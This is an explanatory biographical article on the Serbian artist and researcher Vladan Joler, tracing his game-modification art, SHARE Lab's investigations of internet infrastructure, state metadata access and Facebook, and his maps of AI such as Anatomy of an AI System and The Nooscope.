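# Vladan Joler: from game art in Novi Sad to SHARE Lab and maps of artificial intelligence

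## Studies, game art and teaching in Novi Sad

Vladan Joler (born 1977) is a Serbian artist, researcher and digital-rights activist. He makes very large diagrams of the labour, raw materials, data and money behind digital technology. His best-known diagram, *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018, with the researcher Kate Crawford), maps the manufacture, use and disposal of a single Amazon smart speaker. The Museum of Modern Art in New York and the Victoria and Albert Museum in London both hold his work. He co-founded the SHARE Foundation, a digital-rights organisation. The Belgrade weekly Vreme reported that he resigned from the University of Novi Sad in September 2025, after 25 years.

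Joler's field is new media art, which is art made with or about computers, networks and software. Artists in this field may write their own programs or alter someone else's. They make a game modification by changing a computer game's code, images or rules to create a new work.

Joler's later diagrams belong to critical cartography, a kind of map-making that aims to show who holds power in a system and treats every map as a partial view. When he and the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli presented a diagram of machine learning in 2020, they wrote that "any map is a partial perspective, a way to provoke debate." He gathers material for these maps through data investigation. Companies and ministries rarely let outsiders look inside their systems, so investigators reconstruct them from network traces, leaked files, patents and public records. To find out which firms learn of a visit to a news site,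 for instance, an investigator can record every connection the browser opens while the page loads. The two practices are somewhat at odds, since an investigation aims at facts that anyone can check, while a map of power is openly an argument. Joler came to both through street protest and computer games.

### Student years, 1996–2000

Vladan Joler was born in Novi Sad, Serbia's second city, according to his entry in Monoskop, an online encyclopedia of the arts. The city already had a tradition of media art. In *Examples of Media Art (Novi Sad)*, Kojić Mladenov traces Serbian media art to the conceptual artists of Belgrade, Novi Sad and Subotica in the 1970s, and finds that it became important during the 1980s and especially in the war years of the 1990s.

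Joler entered the Academy of Arts in Novi Sad in 1996. Less than two months later, students began protesting against Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, whose government had annulled opposition victories in local elections. Joler finished his studies in October 2000, the month Milošević lost power. The account of his work from those years is his own, published on his website, *Vladan Joler*. He describes a country in extreme poverty and isolation after a decade of war, where cheap, low-tech, political art was "more a necessity than a choice."

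In the first action, in November 1996, Joler and his fellow students hung a large metal whistle, the protesters' symbol, on a monument in the main square of Novi Sad. Later he glued prints of his friends' faces around Milan to protest against the limits that international sanctions placed on their freedom to travel. He won his first award in 1997 for a computer-based installation that played recordings of awkward silences in lifts. In March 1999 he was about to exhibit a surgically removed, inflamed human appendix at a Belgrade cultural centre. The NATO bombing of Yugoslavia began the day after the show was due to open.

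### Arguments in the form of games

Joler traces his turn to game art to issue 22 of *Mute*, a British magazine on art and technology, published in December 2001. It came with a small CD of *Untitled Game*, in which the artist duo JODI had taken apart the shooting game *Quake*. Joler had been playing, making and breaking games on home computers since the mid-1980s, but he calls this one a revelation. He cracked his own copy of *Quake*, replaced all the textures (the images that cover its walls and floors) with a single black-and-white pixel and dismantled the on-screen controls. He called the result *Qexpl1.exe* (2002).

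That work is mostly demolition. The later works have political targets, and they rely on the fact that a game's rules fix who the player is, what counts as winning and which moves exist. Players have to accept all of these rules to make progress, so an artist who changes them can make a claim about the world that players discover by playing.

Joler's website is the only source for the description of *Explorer 98* (2002), which he made with Kristian Lukić and Zvonko Gorečan. It is a real-time strategy game, a genre in which players command armies that all move at once. The battlefield consists of screenshots of Windows Explorer, the program for browsing folders in Microsoft's Windows 98. The soldiers and vehicles come from *Tiberian Sun*, a war game by the American company Westwood. Strategy games usually let the player choose a side, but this one has a single campaign, in which the player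 always fights for Microsoft against "evil terrorists." The lack of choice implies that anyone using Windows has already joined Microsoft's side. The three artists cut and pasted everything in the game from pirate copies they had bought on the Novi Sad black market.

Joler made two more works of this kind in 2003. For *MCTE* (*Multi Consumer Trauma Experience*), he altered *The Sims*, a game in which players keep simulated people fed, rested and supplied with furniture. He put two characters in a household where the usual logic of buying and improving no longer works, and removed the player's control, so the player can only watch them struggle and break down. *Breakout XP* turned the Windows XP desktop into a version of *Breakout*, the 1976 Atari game of bat, ball and bricks. Joler planned but never finished a two-player version in which players would try to delete each other's files. It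 would have been hard to tell from a computer virus.

With *Schengen Information System, Version 1.0.3* (2004), Joler turned from corporations to the state. The real Schengen Information System, in operation since 1995, is a shared European database for tracing people and objects, with a central archive in Strasbourg. In Joler's game, the player is an activist who has trained to break into the building, reach the archive and destroy the data. Armies already used computer games to train soldiers, and Joler adapted the format to a break-in. The subject was also relevant to an artist from Serbia, whose citizens needed visas for the Schengen countries until the end of 2009. LABoral's *Schengen Information System, Version 1.0.3* (2008), a catalogue page from an art centre in Gijón, Spain, has almost the same wording as the description on Joler's website, so it confirms that the work circulated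 but is not an independent assessment. According to that description, Joler modelled the game's setting on publicly accessible information and built it with the engine of the commercial game *Unreal*. This matters for his later work because he was already piecing together a closed system from open sources, though for a fiction.

The longest-running project was the work of a group, Eastwood – Real Time Strategy Group. *Artists Statement*, in the archive of the international electronic art symposium ISEA, lists Lukić, Joler and Gorečan as its founders in 2002. Monoskop's *Eastwood* gives the same year but leaves out Gorečan. The name is presumably a joke on Westwood.

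Eastwood modified *Civilization*, the series by the American designer Sid Meier in which each player leads a nation from prehistory, expanding, trading, researching and fighting. LABoral's *Civilization IV* describes the first result, *Civilization IV – Age of Empire* (2004), as a radical modification of *Civilization III* (2001). The artists replaced the nations with global media and technology conglomerates. According to *Eastwood*, a page in the archive of the Berlin media art festival transmediale, they changed the actors and environments but kept the logic of the original. The satire works because a game about conquest still makes sense with companies in place of empires, which gives the player a reason to wonder how different the two are.

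The title was also a provocation. Eastwood used the number IV before Meier's own *Civilization IV* appeared in 2005, and LABoral reads this as questioning whether anyone should be able to own a word like "civilization." By 2006 the artists and Meier's studio were each working on a *Civilization V*. In Eastwood's version, *Age of Love* (2008), social media companies such as Facebook and YouTube compete for dominance using tactics that include "emotional blackmail," "tribal marketing" and "love bombing," which means winning people over with a flood of affection. Joler's website lists a third part, *Age of Warcraft* (2015), about automated cyberwar.

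The group from Novi Sad was small, but it showed these works internationally. Monoskop lists showings at Ars Electronica in Linz, the International Film Festival Rotterdam and the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco, among others. A modified game can make a comparison vivid, but it gives the player no evidence that Facebook or Microsoft behaves as the rules suggest. LABoral describes *Age of Empire* as presenting a map that connects the military, the entertainment business, the pharmaceutical industry and the internet economy. Joler was drawing such connections more than a decade before the diagrams that made him famous, but he had not yet started to document them.

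### kuda.org and the exhibitions

Joler found collaborators and an audience in Novi Sad through kuda.org, a new media centre there. Ars Electronica's *kuda.org* describes it as a network of artists, theorists and media researchers, and lists Lukić among its people. World-Information.Org, a touring exhibition and conference about the politics of information technology, came to Serbia in the spring of 2003, with kuda.org and the Museum of Contemporary Art in Belgrade as the local partners. The Viennese organisation Public Netbase had started the project.

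The exhibition opened in Novi Sad on 22 March 2003, during a state of emergency and ten days after the assassination of the prime minister, Zoran Đinđić. kuda.org's *WORLD-INFORMATION.ORG @ SERBIA* (2003) describes 32 displays on topics such as biometric devices and the mining of personal data for direct marketing, along with a section on surveillance technology that included fingerprint scanners and implantable tracking devices. Joler and Eastwood both exhibited in the art section. In April the show moved to Belgrade, with a conference on disinformation and the control of information. Joler's website calls the Novi Sad edition a possible "foundational moment" for digital art in the country after the wars. He had a stake in that scene, but the exhibition's subjects do resemble those of his work over the next fifteen years.

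Five years later, Joler was choosing the subjects himself. *Territories and Resources of Virtual Worlds* (2008), an announcement from the Novi Sad film festival Cinema City, names Lukić and Joler as programme directors of the festival's new media section. Their exhibition was held in cargo containers around the city centre from 14 to 21 June 2008. It included *Google Will Eat Itself*, a scheme by Ubermorgen, Alessandro Ludovico and Paolo Cirio to earn money from Google's advertisements and spend it on Google shares. Bureau d'Études, a French group that draws dense charts of political and economic power, also exhibited. Joler had appeared alongside the group in the 2003 show and now selected its work, well before he published such charts of his own.

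The theme of the 2008 programme is the clearest link to that later work. Lukić and Joler treated social networks, online games and virtual worlds as newly opened territories, and argued in Cinema City's *New Media* (2008) that the resource their owners were after was the users. On 15 June, Joler spoke in a conference session on how socialising online could also be economic exploitation. His later writing extends the term extractivism, an economy built on taking resources, from minerals to human labour and data, an idea already present in outline in the 2008 programme.

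In June 2009, during the financial crisis, the festival took money as its theme under the title *Wealth of Nations*. Lukić argues in Cinema City's *WEALTH OF NATIONS* (2009) that money is never only a measure of value, because it also regulates how people relate to one another and can be seen as the basis of social power. He writes that finance belongs to a small group who work "like priests or shamans," and wonders whether the system would collapse if enough people came to understand it. Joler later expressed a similar hope that showing people how Facebook's hidden algorithms work would be a first step towards resisting them.

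Joler's part in the 2009 event is less certain. His website credits him as an organiser with Lukić and Gordana Nikolić, but Cinema City's *Invitation to Conference "Wealth of Nations"* (2009) names only the other two as conference editors. He may have worked mainly on the exhibition. The invitation lists Pasquinelli and Felix Stalder, a media theorist from Zurich, among the speakers. Joler later made maps with both of them.

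### Teaching and the doctorate

Vreme's figure of 25 years at the university implies that Joler started working there around 2000, the year he finished his studies. CCCB's *Vladan Joler*, a profile from the Centre for Contemporary Culture in Barcelona, shows that he was chair of the New Media department by April 2018. BIRN Summer School's *Vladan Joler*, an undated profile from a training programme for investigative journalists, describes him as an associate professor and chair. Monoskop's 2023 entry calls him a professor, which in Serbia can mean an assistant, associate or full professor, so his highest rank and the dates of his promotions are unclear. All three profiles either predate his resignation or are undated, so none is evidence of a current post.

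His website also lists talks elsewhere, including at the School of Visual Arts in New York in 2016, a media policy institute in Oxford in 2018 and the Politecnico di Milano in 2025.

Serbia's national research register, eNauka, lists a 2023 doctoral thesis in its entry *Joler, Vladan*, with a title that translates as "Internet atlas: research, mapping and visualisation of invisible infrastructures." The entry doesn't name the university that awarded the degree, which remains unconfirmed. By then, Joler had taught for about two decades and had already made his most famous map. The thesis title closely follows that of *Invisible Infrastructures*, a series of investigations that he and his colleagues published in 2015.

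### Radiation Hunters

Joler traces that interest in the invisible to a journey in 2013, though his website is again the only source for this account. After the 2011 meltdown at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, a project called Safecast began equipping ordinary people to measure radiation and share the readings openly. Joler credits the prototype device to the MIT Media Lab. His friend Bilal Ghalib, an artist and activist, had used one of the first in Iraq. The two men then found NATO maps showing where the alliance had fired depleted uranium, a dense, weakly radioactive metal used in armour-piercing ammunition, during its bombing campaigns in the former Yugoslavia. They took the maps to Kosovo, Bosnia and Serbia to collect radiation data, and called the project *Radiation Hunters*.

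Joler reports no readings from the trip, so it is hard to judge as research, but the method was new for him. In the Schengen game he had used public information as material for a fiction. On this trip he took a powerful institution's own documents into the field and made his own measurements. He writes that the trip sparked his interest in "seeing the invisible." Soon afterwards his attention moved from radioactive particles to data flows.

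## The SHARE Foundation and the investigations of SHARE Lab

Joler came to digital-rights work through a music festival. According to his CV on SHARE Lab's site, *Vladan Joler*, he was creative director of EXIT from 2001 to 2010. EXIT began as a student movement for democracy and grew into a large summer festival in Novi Sad's Petrovaradin fortress. In April 2011 EXIT's foundation and a new group, SHARE, held a free conference in Belgrade, with talks on internet activism by day and concerts by night. It included more than 100 events, according to Joler's website. The second Belgrade conference, in 2012, drew over two thousand activists, bloggers, programmers and artists. That October the organisers took the format to Beirut.

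In the interview *Quantification Madness* (Joler and Minichbauer, 2018), Joler says he found that bringing people together did little to help them deal with actual problems, so SHARE recruited lawyers, media theorists and computer forensics specialists. When someone attacked an independent news site or put pressure on a journalist, SHARE could investigate the attack and give legal advice. Joler compares this to a Red Cross for cyberspace. In 2013 the foundation added SHARE Defense, a team that monitors violations and proposes policy. The foundation also trains newcomers, and since 2017 its SHARE Monastery programme, which includes a summer school on digital rights, has hosted more than 30 events.

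Joler dates the SHARE Foundation to 2011 in the interview and to 2012 in his CV. The earlier date may refer to the first conference and the later one to formal registration, but he doesn't explain the difference. He calls himself a co-founder without naming the others. His CV, whose latest entries are from about 2019, lists him as director from 2012 to 2017 and then as a board member. An undated transmediale profile that lists him as director fits the 2012–2017 period. His own website, updated since 2025, also lists him as "co-founder and director." He may have returned to the post, or the phrase may cover his whole time there, so "co-founder" is the safer title for 2026.

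### Invisible Infrastructures

Running a big organisation takes a lot of planning and grant applications, and some of SHARE's members wanted to do research instead. They formed SHARE Lab, led by Joler, and began by studying the basics of how the internet is put together.

The opening story in SHARE Lab's *Invisible Infrastructures* follows a single packet, one of the small chunks into which computers split everything they send. A packet has content and a header, which works like the outside of an envelope. The header is a form of metadata, which is data about a communication rather than its content. This packet is 60 bytes long, and its only purpose is to let Facebook know that someone in Serbia has typed the company's address into a browser.

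The researchers used traceroute, a diagnostic tool that sends test packets along a route and lists the devices that reply. The packet leaves a home router in Novi Sad, soon reaches the Belgrade building of the user's internet provider, SBB, and continues through Frankfurt, Dublin and Ashburn, Virginia, to a Facebook data centre in North Carolina. It covers more than 9,000 kilometres in about a second. The article's route also includes a farm in Cornwall where, according to revelations in 2014, the British intelligence agency GCHQ was copying internet traffic. The trace lists no device there, so this leg is a guess, though a reasonable one because major transatlantic cables come ashore nearby.

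In February 2015 SHARE Lab did the same for the whole country. The researchers looked up which IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) belong to Serbia and traced routes to 300,000 of them across 30 providers. They extracted the connections with a short script, removed the end users' devices and drew the remaining 4,000 or so routers and servers as a network of dots and lines. The drawing omits devices that didn't answer the test messages. Whoever runs the points where several providers meet is well placed to filter, slow or record the traffic.

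A month later SHARE Lab traced the routes to the 100 websites most popular in Serbia. Only 27 had their servers in the country, and one company hosted more than half of those. About half of the packets passed through Frankfurt. All traffic from the lab to Serbian sites went through one router in Belgrade, but the lab's provider was SBB, and a customer of another provider might have seen different routes. The researchers contrast this concentration with the early idea of the internet as a decentralised mesh. Joler and his colleague Olivia Solis Villaverde found something closer to that idea in Havana in 2016, where residents had linked thousands of households with their own cables and wireless equipment.

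Tracing can find a bottleneck, but it can't reveal who is listening there. For that the researchers needed documents. In April 2014 they had used freedom-of-information requests to obtain about 2,000 pages on a 2012 inspection of telecom companies and security agencies by Serbia's data protection commissioner. The law obliged the companies to keep metadata for 12 months, including who called whom, when, and through which base station. In the files, SHARE Lab found four ways for the state to get at it:

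- An agency sends the company a request, by email, fax or phone or in person, and a special department answers it. Outsiders can at least review these requests afterwards.
- Police and intelligence officers log in to an application that some companies have set up for them, and search the records themselves. They don't have to submit a court order.
- One mobile company sent its users' metadata to the Security Intelligence Agency (BIA) automatically, every day.
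- Another company, which sold landline and internet services, gave the BIA a direct connection to its systems. The agency could also use it to intercept communications.

SHARE Lab concluded that the daily delivery and the direct connection had no legal basis. The evidence for both practices is the strongest in the series because it comes from an official inspection rather than the researchers' own deductions, although it describes the situation in 2012.

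### What metadata reveals

In July 2015 a leak let the lab test how much an agency could learn from such records. WikiLeaks and Transparency Toolkit published a searchable archive of emails from Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments. SHARE Lab's *Hacking Team* (2015) reported that at least one Serbian security service had negotiated to buy the software, and that the Ministry of Defence appeared as a trial user. Years later, Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, cited reports of spyware aimed at activists as one reason internet freedom in Serbia was declining.

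For a longer study that October, the researchers used only the email headers from about 60 accounts, not the text of the messages. The headers contain the sender, recipient, time and subject line, and sometimes the sender's IP address. SHARE Lab used the record of who wrote to whom to draw up a likely organisation chart. The man at the centre, "Mr. D," sent more emails around four in the morning than at any other hour. This pattern changed for a week in September 2014, and other metadata placed him in Singapore on those days. Because the two kinds of evidence agree, the inference that he was there is convincing. The researchers also found no trace of the Washington office that Hacking Team claimed to have, but this is weaker evidence because many headers contain no location.

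Unlike the people at Hacking Team, the subject of the next study had agreed to be studied. "Mr. J" was a Swiss journalist assigned to expose his own private life, and in June 2015 he visited Tactical Tech, a Berlin organisation that studies the politics of data. He provided his browsing history. SHARE Lab's *Browsing Histories* (2017) describes how researchers from the two groups analysed two months of it during a week in Berlin in August 2016. They started with the addresses of the pages he had opened and the times of his visits.

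The researchers found his name within minutes by sorting his visits to Facebook profiles, where his own presumably stood out. Facebook requires people to use their real names. Other Facebook addresses showed them part of his social circle. Google puts search terms into the address of its results page, so they could read his queries in order. The addresses from Google Maps contained the routes it had suggested to him and the areas he had zoomed in on. On Airbnb, they looked for the point where he stopped browsing and contacted a host, because that usually means a decision. The listing he settled on included a photograph of the bed in Singapore where he must have slept.

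They then plotted his activity by the hour. His weeks in Hong Kong and Singapore in April looked quite different from his more regular days in Switzerland, and a gap in early May was probably a holiday. They also mapped the trackers, hidden code that informs other companies of visits, on the sites he had used. Google, Facebook and Twitter were among the companies with the most trackers, according to *What does your browsing history say about you?* (2017), a summary that a SHARE Foundation employee wrote for the European digital-rights network EDRi. Finally, they ran an article he had read through Google's language-analysis software and found that it could tag his reading by topic.

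The name was easy to check, since Mr. J had volunteered. Other findings are less certain. The researchers point out that a route on a map may be an actual journey or only an idea. They also describe him as an expatriate in Switzerland, citing a Facebook group for expats in Zurich, and later as a Swiss journalist. Both could be true if he worked for a Swiss paper, but a visit to a group's page isn't enough to tell. As for why he had been reading about mercenaries and looking for jobs, the researchers consider whether he is a budding extremist or a reporter with a secret source, then decide that he is probably just tired of his work. EDRi warned in a related article that anyone who profiles people from metadata has to fill the gaps with assumptions, which may be wrong.

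### Facebook Algorithmic Factory

Facebook was harder to investigate because the lab had no leak from the company and no volunteer inside it. Joler and Andrej Petrovski did most of the research for *Facebook Algorithmic Factory* (2016), a large map with three articles, and Kristijan Lukić and Jan Krasni contributed. They planned to list everything that goes into Facebook and everything that comes out, then work out what must happen in between.

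Readers can check most of the inputs. SHARE Lab's *Immaterial Labour and Data Harvesting* (2016) draws on Facebook's data policy, the fields that users fill in and the access its phone apps ask for, such as precise location and the call log. It also uses the lab's earlier study of the 50 sites most visited from Serbia. That study found Facebook cookies, small files that let a company recognise a browser, on 46% of the sites and Google cookies on 90%.

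The outputs are also visible, because Facebook has to show advertisers what they can buy. Advertisers could target people by age, gender, language, location, interests, behaviour, or connection to a particular page or event. For example, they could select frequent travellers or Americans of a certain political leaning.

To study the middle of the process, the researchers turned to about 8,000 Facebook patents. SHARE Lab's *Human Data Banks and Algorithmic Labour* (2016) offers a "possible interpretation" of them, in which one database logs what users do, another holds what they post, and a third records the links between people and things. All three feed the "social graph," a network in which every user, photo, place and event is a node. If two people like the same photo, the graph connects them through it.

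Other patents describe what algorithms could do with this material. One, on "routine estimation," uses the hourly location of a user's phone. The algorithm finds places where the phone is at the same hour on the same day each week, and identifies which is home, which is work and which is the gym. Joler and Petrovski matched this patent to the option that lets advertisers target frequent travellers. Another patent covers guessing household income from jobs, education, purchases and the brands visible in a user's photos.

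These matches are the weak part of the map. SHARE Lab's *Quantified Lives on Discount* states that the connections from the advertisers' options back to data sources and algorithms are "based only on our assumptions." Some assumptions are safe enough, since targeting by gender surely uses the gender that people enter in their profiles. But Facebook also sold access to groups by "ethnic affinity," and explained only that this reflected how people used the site and what they shared. The researchers suspected that friendships were a factor but could not find out more.

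Patents are imperfect evidence of what a company does, because it can patent a method and never use it. SHARE Lab also expected that Facebook had already replaced many of the methods in these patents. Joler told Minichbauer that the map was "symbolic" and that the process had probably never looked like that at any one moment.

The lab had hoped to measure the real system but gave up. Joler explained that a researcher contaminates the experiment by visiting even a single website, and that there are too many inputs to tell which causes what. An outsider can therefore establish what Facebook collects, what it sells and which methods it has sought to patent, but would need access to the company's own systems to find out why a particular person saw a particular advertisement. Joler is sceptical even of full transparency, which he thinks would make it easier for firms such as the political consultancy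 Cambridge Analytica to target voters.

The word "factory" introduces an argument about labour that is separate from the technical reconstruction. SHARE Lab multiplied a billion users by 20 minutes a day and got more than 300 million hours of unpaid work a day. The arithmetic is correct, but whether scrolling counts as work is a theoretical question. The researchers rely on the theorist Tiziana Terranova, who saw users' free labour as a source of value in the digital economy. They are not quite consistent, since elsewhere in the same article they describe users as supplying the raw material and algorithms as doing the labour. Joler's colleague Djordje Krivokapić preferred that version when they presented the research at the Berlin conference re:publica in 2017, saying "We are the raw material."

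### Information warfare and the Belgrade cameras

The foundation's monitoring of attacks on the media gave the lab a long record of individual cases. Joler's map *Topography of the Information Warfare* (2016) draws on five years of monitoring and more than 400 documented violations in Serbia. SHARE Lab's *Mapping and Quantifying Political Information Warfare Part 1* (2016) covers propaganda and attacks on online media, including floods of traffic that knock a site offline. Part 2 covers social media, arrests and detentions. The researchers found that ruling-party figures dominated media appearances, that a few agencies supplied much of the news, and that political actors used special software to manipulate comment sections.

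In *Serbia*, an OBC Transeuropa interview, a SHARE researcher explained that the attacks mostly targeted small independent sites and blogs that criticised the government or exposed corruption. That pattern suggests a motive but doesn't prove who gave the orders, and the map deliberately concentrates on unknown actors and on companies with no visible ties to officials. Joler believes that others use the same methods worldwide, which Serbian cases alone can't show. In 2025 he went back to collecting accounts one by one, for databases of testimony about violence against protesters.

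The Serbian government had bought face-recognition technology from the Chinese company Huawei and disclosed very little about it. Activists, digital-rights groups and residents in Belgrade responded with a campaign called Thousands of Cameras (*Hiljade kamera*), in which they located and documented the street cameras. According to Joler's website, they found far more than the authorities had acknowledged. Joler made the map *Architecture of the Face Recognition System* (2020) for the campaign. It draws on patents, official documents and public technical data to connect the local cameras to the companies and political interests behind them.

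Joler writes that Belgrade was the first European city to introduce biometric mass surveillance across its whole territory, but this is the campaign's account. A count of cameras shows where the equipment is, but not whether anyone is using it to identify passers-by. In 2022 the Interior Ministry proposed a bill that provided for fixed and mobile cameras with analytical software, and the SHARE Foundation published a paper against it, as Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act* reported. The bill is clearer evidence of the authorities' intentions than the cameras are, and it suggests that the ministry wanted to keep this kind of surveillance and give it a firmer legal basis.

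The dispute over who may watch Belgrade's cameras continued in 2026. In May, Zukas (2026) reported in *How a Protest Activist Exposed Serbia's Airport Surveillance Free-for-All*, a post on a VPN company's blog, that the data protection commissioner had found a violation at Belgrade's airport. According to the finding, the airport had given border police, customs and the BIA access to its cameras without the data-sharing agreements that the law requires. The airport's cameras are separate from those in the city's streets, so the finding does not show whether the police now use face recognition there.

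### Recognition and the last posts

The Facebook research made Joler known well beyond Serbia. His CV lists coverage by the BBC and the German edition of *Wired*, an exhibition in London and a presentation at the French data protection authority. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, named him one of 50 people who made the internet a better place in 2016.

SHARE Lab seems to have stopped publishing soon afterwards. In July 2026 the newest article on its site was still *The Human Fabric of the Facebook Pyramid*, from May 2017, about the people and power relations inside Facebook. The investigations also appeared in print. Petrovski told RIPE Labs, a site for network engineers, about plans for a book of the lab's material with the working title "Internet Privacy Atlas." This project probably became *Critical Cartography of the Internet and Beyond* (2019), a large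 volume of maps and diagrams from 2014 to 2018. The book opens with the packet from Novi Sad and ends with *Anatomy of an AI System*, in which Joler extended the same method from cables and patents to mines and factories.

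## The maps of AI made with Kate Crawford and Matteo Pasquinelli

In 2017 Joler went to India with the Mozilla Open IoT Caravan, a travelling programme on internet-connected household devices. According to Joler's website, he and students from the National Institute of Design visited the ship graveyard at Alang, villages where people process electronic waste, and mines across the state of Gujarat. He calls the research "foundational" to his interest in the materials of technology and in inequality.

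He described Alang in an essay for Rogers's *The Craft Edition* (2017), a collection of field notes from the programme. Workers there dismantle ocean-going ships in dangerous conditions. Hundreds of shops along the edge of the yard sort and resell the parts, from engines to bed sheets, and a nearby restaurant serves food on a ship's old plates. Joler compared the scene to an exploded view, a technical drawing that shows a machine with its parts separated. He contrasted the ships, whose parts stay in use long after dismantling, with electronics that their makers don't want anyone to repair, such as Apple devices held shut by a special screw. The essay leaves out the e-waste villages and the mines, but both kinds of place appear on his next map, which is also an exploded view.

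### Anatomy of an AI System

Joler made that map with Kate Crawford, an Australian researcher who was then at New York University and Microsoft Research and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In a 2020 podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *Kate Crawford, Atlas of AI*, she recalled that she and Joler started at a retreat with a small piece of paper and the question of what goes into a voice assistant. They began with the components inside the device, then worked back to the mines and forward to the waste tips. As the map grew, they used larger and larger sheets, and at one point they had ten.

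It is unclear how Joler and Crawford divided the work on *Anatomy of an AI System*. The Victoria and Albert Museum's catalogue record credits both as designers. Joler's name comes first on the map and Crawford's on the accompanying essay, which may indicate who led on each.

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) maps the "birth, life and death" of the Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions and commands through Amazon's assistant, Alexa. From left to right, the map begins and ends with the Earth's crust. From top to bottom, it begins with a person talking to the Echo and ends with the accumulated human knowledge that companies use to train AI.

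The map's basic unit is a triangle adapted from Karl Marx. One corner is for the workers, another for their tools and materials, and the third for what they produce. Notes around each triangle list the owner, the profit, the waste and the hazards. The product of one triangle becomes the raw material of the next, so a reader can follow the Echo's metal like this:

- Miners dig up ore that took geological processes billions of years to form. The notes on this stage include child labour, cave-ins and contaminated groundwater.
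- Smelters and refiners turn the ore into metal. Refining one ton of rare earth elements leaves about 75 cubic metres of acidic waste water and a ton of radioactive residue.
- Component manufacturers make the metal into parts. Their workers may be exposed to toxic gases such as arsine.
- Assembly workers put the parts together. The notes mention illegal working hours and crowded dormitories.
- Distributors ship the Echo to its owner, who eventually throws it away. It ends up in a dump, where other workers salvage what they can.

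A scale beside the triangles compares monthly incomes. Miners in Congo and landfill workers in India are near the bottom, and American engineers and managers are near the top. Users are on the scale too, as unpaid labour. In the Facebook research, SHARE Lab had wavered between calling users workers and calling them raw material. Crawford and Joler decided they are both, as well as customers and products. Someone who buys an Echo also supplies Amazon with recordings of speech and helps improve the system by reacting to it. If a user has to repeat a question, for example, Amazon can infer that Alexa's first answer was unsatisfactory.

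The facts on the map vary in how closely they relate to the Echo. The essay begins its account of mining with lithium from Bolivia's salt flats, but the Echo runs on mains power and needs a battery only for its mobile base. The essay's evidence about cobalt miners comes from Amnesty International's research on the batteries of 16 multinational brands, not from Amazon's own suppliers. The "single" Echo is therefore a composite of what researchers know about the electronics industry in general.

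In their best-known comparison, Crawford and Joler calculate that a child in a Congolese mine, earning a dollar a day, would have to work for more than 700,000 years to match what Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, made in one day in early 2018. The arithmetic is right, but this comparison also needs caution because it sets a wage against a change in wealth. The figure for Bezos, an average of $275 million a day over five months, comes from a Bloomberg index of billionaires' fortunes, which rise and fall with share prices. The inequality is enormous, but a different five months could have produced a very different number.

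Crawford and Joler write that a full accounting of the costs is "almost impossible" and call their map the barest outline. They point out that Intel, which had more than 19,000 suppliers, took more than four years to understand its own supply chain well enough to keep Congolese tantalum, a metal used in electronics, out of its microprocessors. This is a good reason for the map's gaps, but it also means that the map shows the kinds of work and damage involved better than the amount of each. The curator Beatrice Galilee claimed more for the project when she told CNN that it shows "how many people and how much energy" AI requires.

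The map and essay came out in September 2018 and went on show at the V&A the same month. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) highlighted the relationship between Amazon and the Echo's owner, in which each works for the other but the company benefits more. A year later the map won one of Britain's main design awards. The Design Museum's *Beazley Designs of the Year 2019* lists it as the overall winner and the digital category winner.

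Museums also began to collect *Anatomy of an AI System*. The V&A's copy has a 2019 accession number. MoMA describes its copy as a gift of the designers, and the map's page on musefully, an independent site that reuses MoMA's data, also gives a 2019 accession number. Joler's website dates the Design Museum's acquisition to 2020. From May 2022 to November 2024, a MoMA gallery inspired by the map showed works about production networks.

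MoMA also showed a 24-foot screen of AI-generated imagery by the artist Refik Anadol. Cybernetic Forests' *Ideologies of Awe & AI Art at the MoMA* contrasts it with Crawford and Joler's map, finding no insight into human creativity in Anadol's piece and treating the map as an alternative model of AI art. The comparison is fair on content, though a wall-sized print with hundreds of labels also impresses people by its size, whether or not they read it. The essay *Alexa's Body* starts from the map but proposes a remedy in the more familiar interface, which designers could use to remind users that they are producers themselves, and so support the workers behind the system.

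### The Nooscope

For his next large map, Joler turned from the supply chain of AI to its mathematics. He made it with Matteo Pasquinelli, a professor of media philosophy at the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design who had spoken at the Novi Sad conference on money in 2009. *The Nooscope Manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2020) came out as a diagram and an essay in May 2020, and the journal *AI & Society* published the essay that November.

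The name "Nooscope" joins the Greek words for knowledge and looking. Pasquinelli and Joler took the idea from the philosopher Leibniz, who hoped that a universal numerical language would strengthen the mind more than the telescope had strengthened the eye. They treat machine learning as an instrument for seeing patterns in more data than people could ever read, though like any lens it also distorts.

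The diagram shows information passing through the instrument like a beam of light. The training data are the source of the light, the learning algorithm compresses it, and the statistical model is the lens that projects it onto the world. Human biases are on the left of the diagram and technical ones on the right. Pasquinelli and Joler distinguish three kinds of bias, which build on one another. Historical bias already exists in society. Dataset bias enters when people choose and label the training examples, and algorithmic bias is the further distortion the algorithm adds as it compresses the examples.

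Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. Its creators downloaded the pictures from the web, and workers on a crowdsourcing platform labelled them for a few cents per task. The collection takes up about 150 gigabytes, while Inception v3, an image-recognition model that Google trained on it, takes up only 92 megabytes. Pasquinelli and Joler treat this ratio as a partial measure of the distortion. The measure is crude because a model that only has to name what is in a picture can safely discard most of the picture.

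A better illustration is DeepDream, a Google experiment that ran such a model in reverse to produce images. The dumbbells it drew always had a human arm attached, evidently because the model had never learned to distinguish the dumbbell from the arm.

Pasquinelli and Joler also argue that machine learning can't recognise something truly new, such as a fresh metaphor or an unfamiliar obstacle on the road. They say it can't create anything new either, because it can only improvise "within the logical boundaries that are set by the training data." In their view, it finds correlations but not causes, and although researchers can look inside a model to some extent, a full explanation of how it works "remains a myth."

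The claim that AI cannot create new things has not held up, at least in mathematics. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a faster way of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. It multiplies two four-by-four matrices in 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. In 2022 AlphaTensor, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, found a method that takes 47, though it works only in a simplified arithmetic that uses just 0 and 1. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, found one that takes 48 and works for ordinary numbers. Neither method existed before, so the systems could not have copied them.

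Pasquinelli and Joler could reply that these methods were implicit in the rules of algebra the systems started from, and so fell within the boundaries. But the same is true of methods found by a human mathematician who starts from those rules. If the boundaries are that wide, the claim no longer separates machines from people. More likely, they generalised too far from the image classifiers and image generators of the 2010s.

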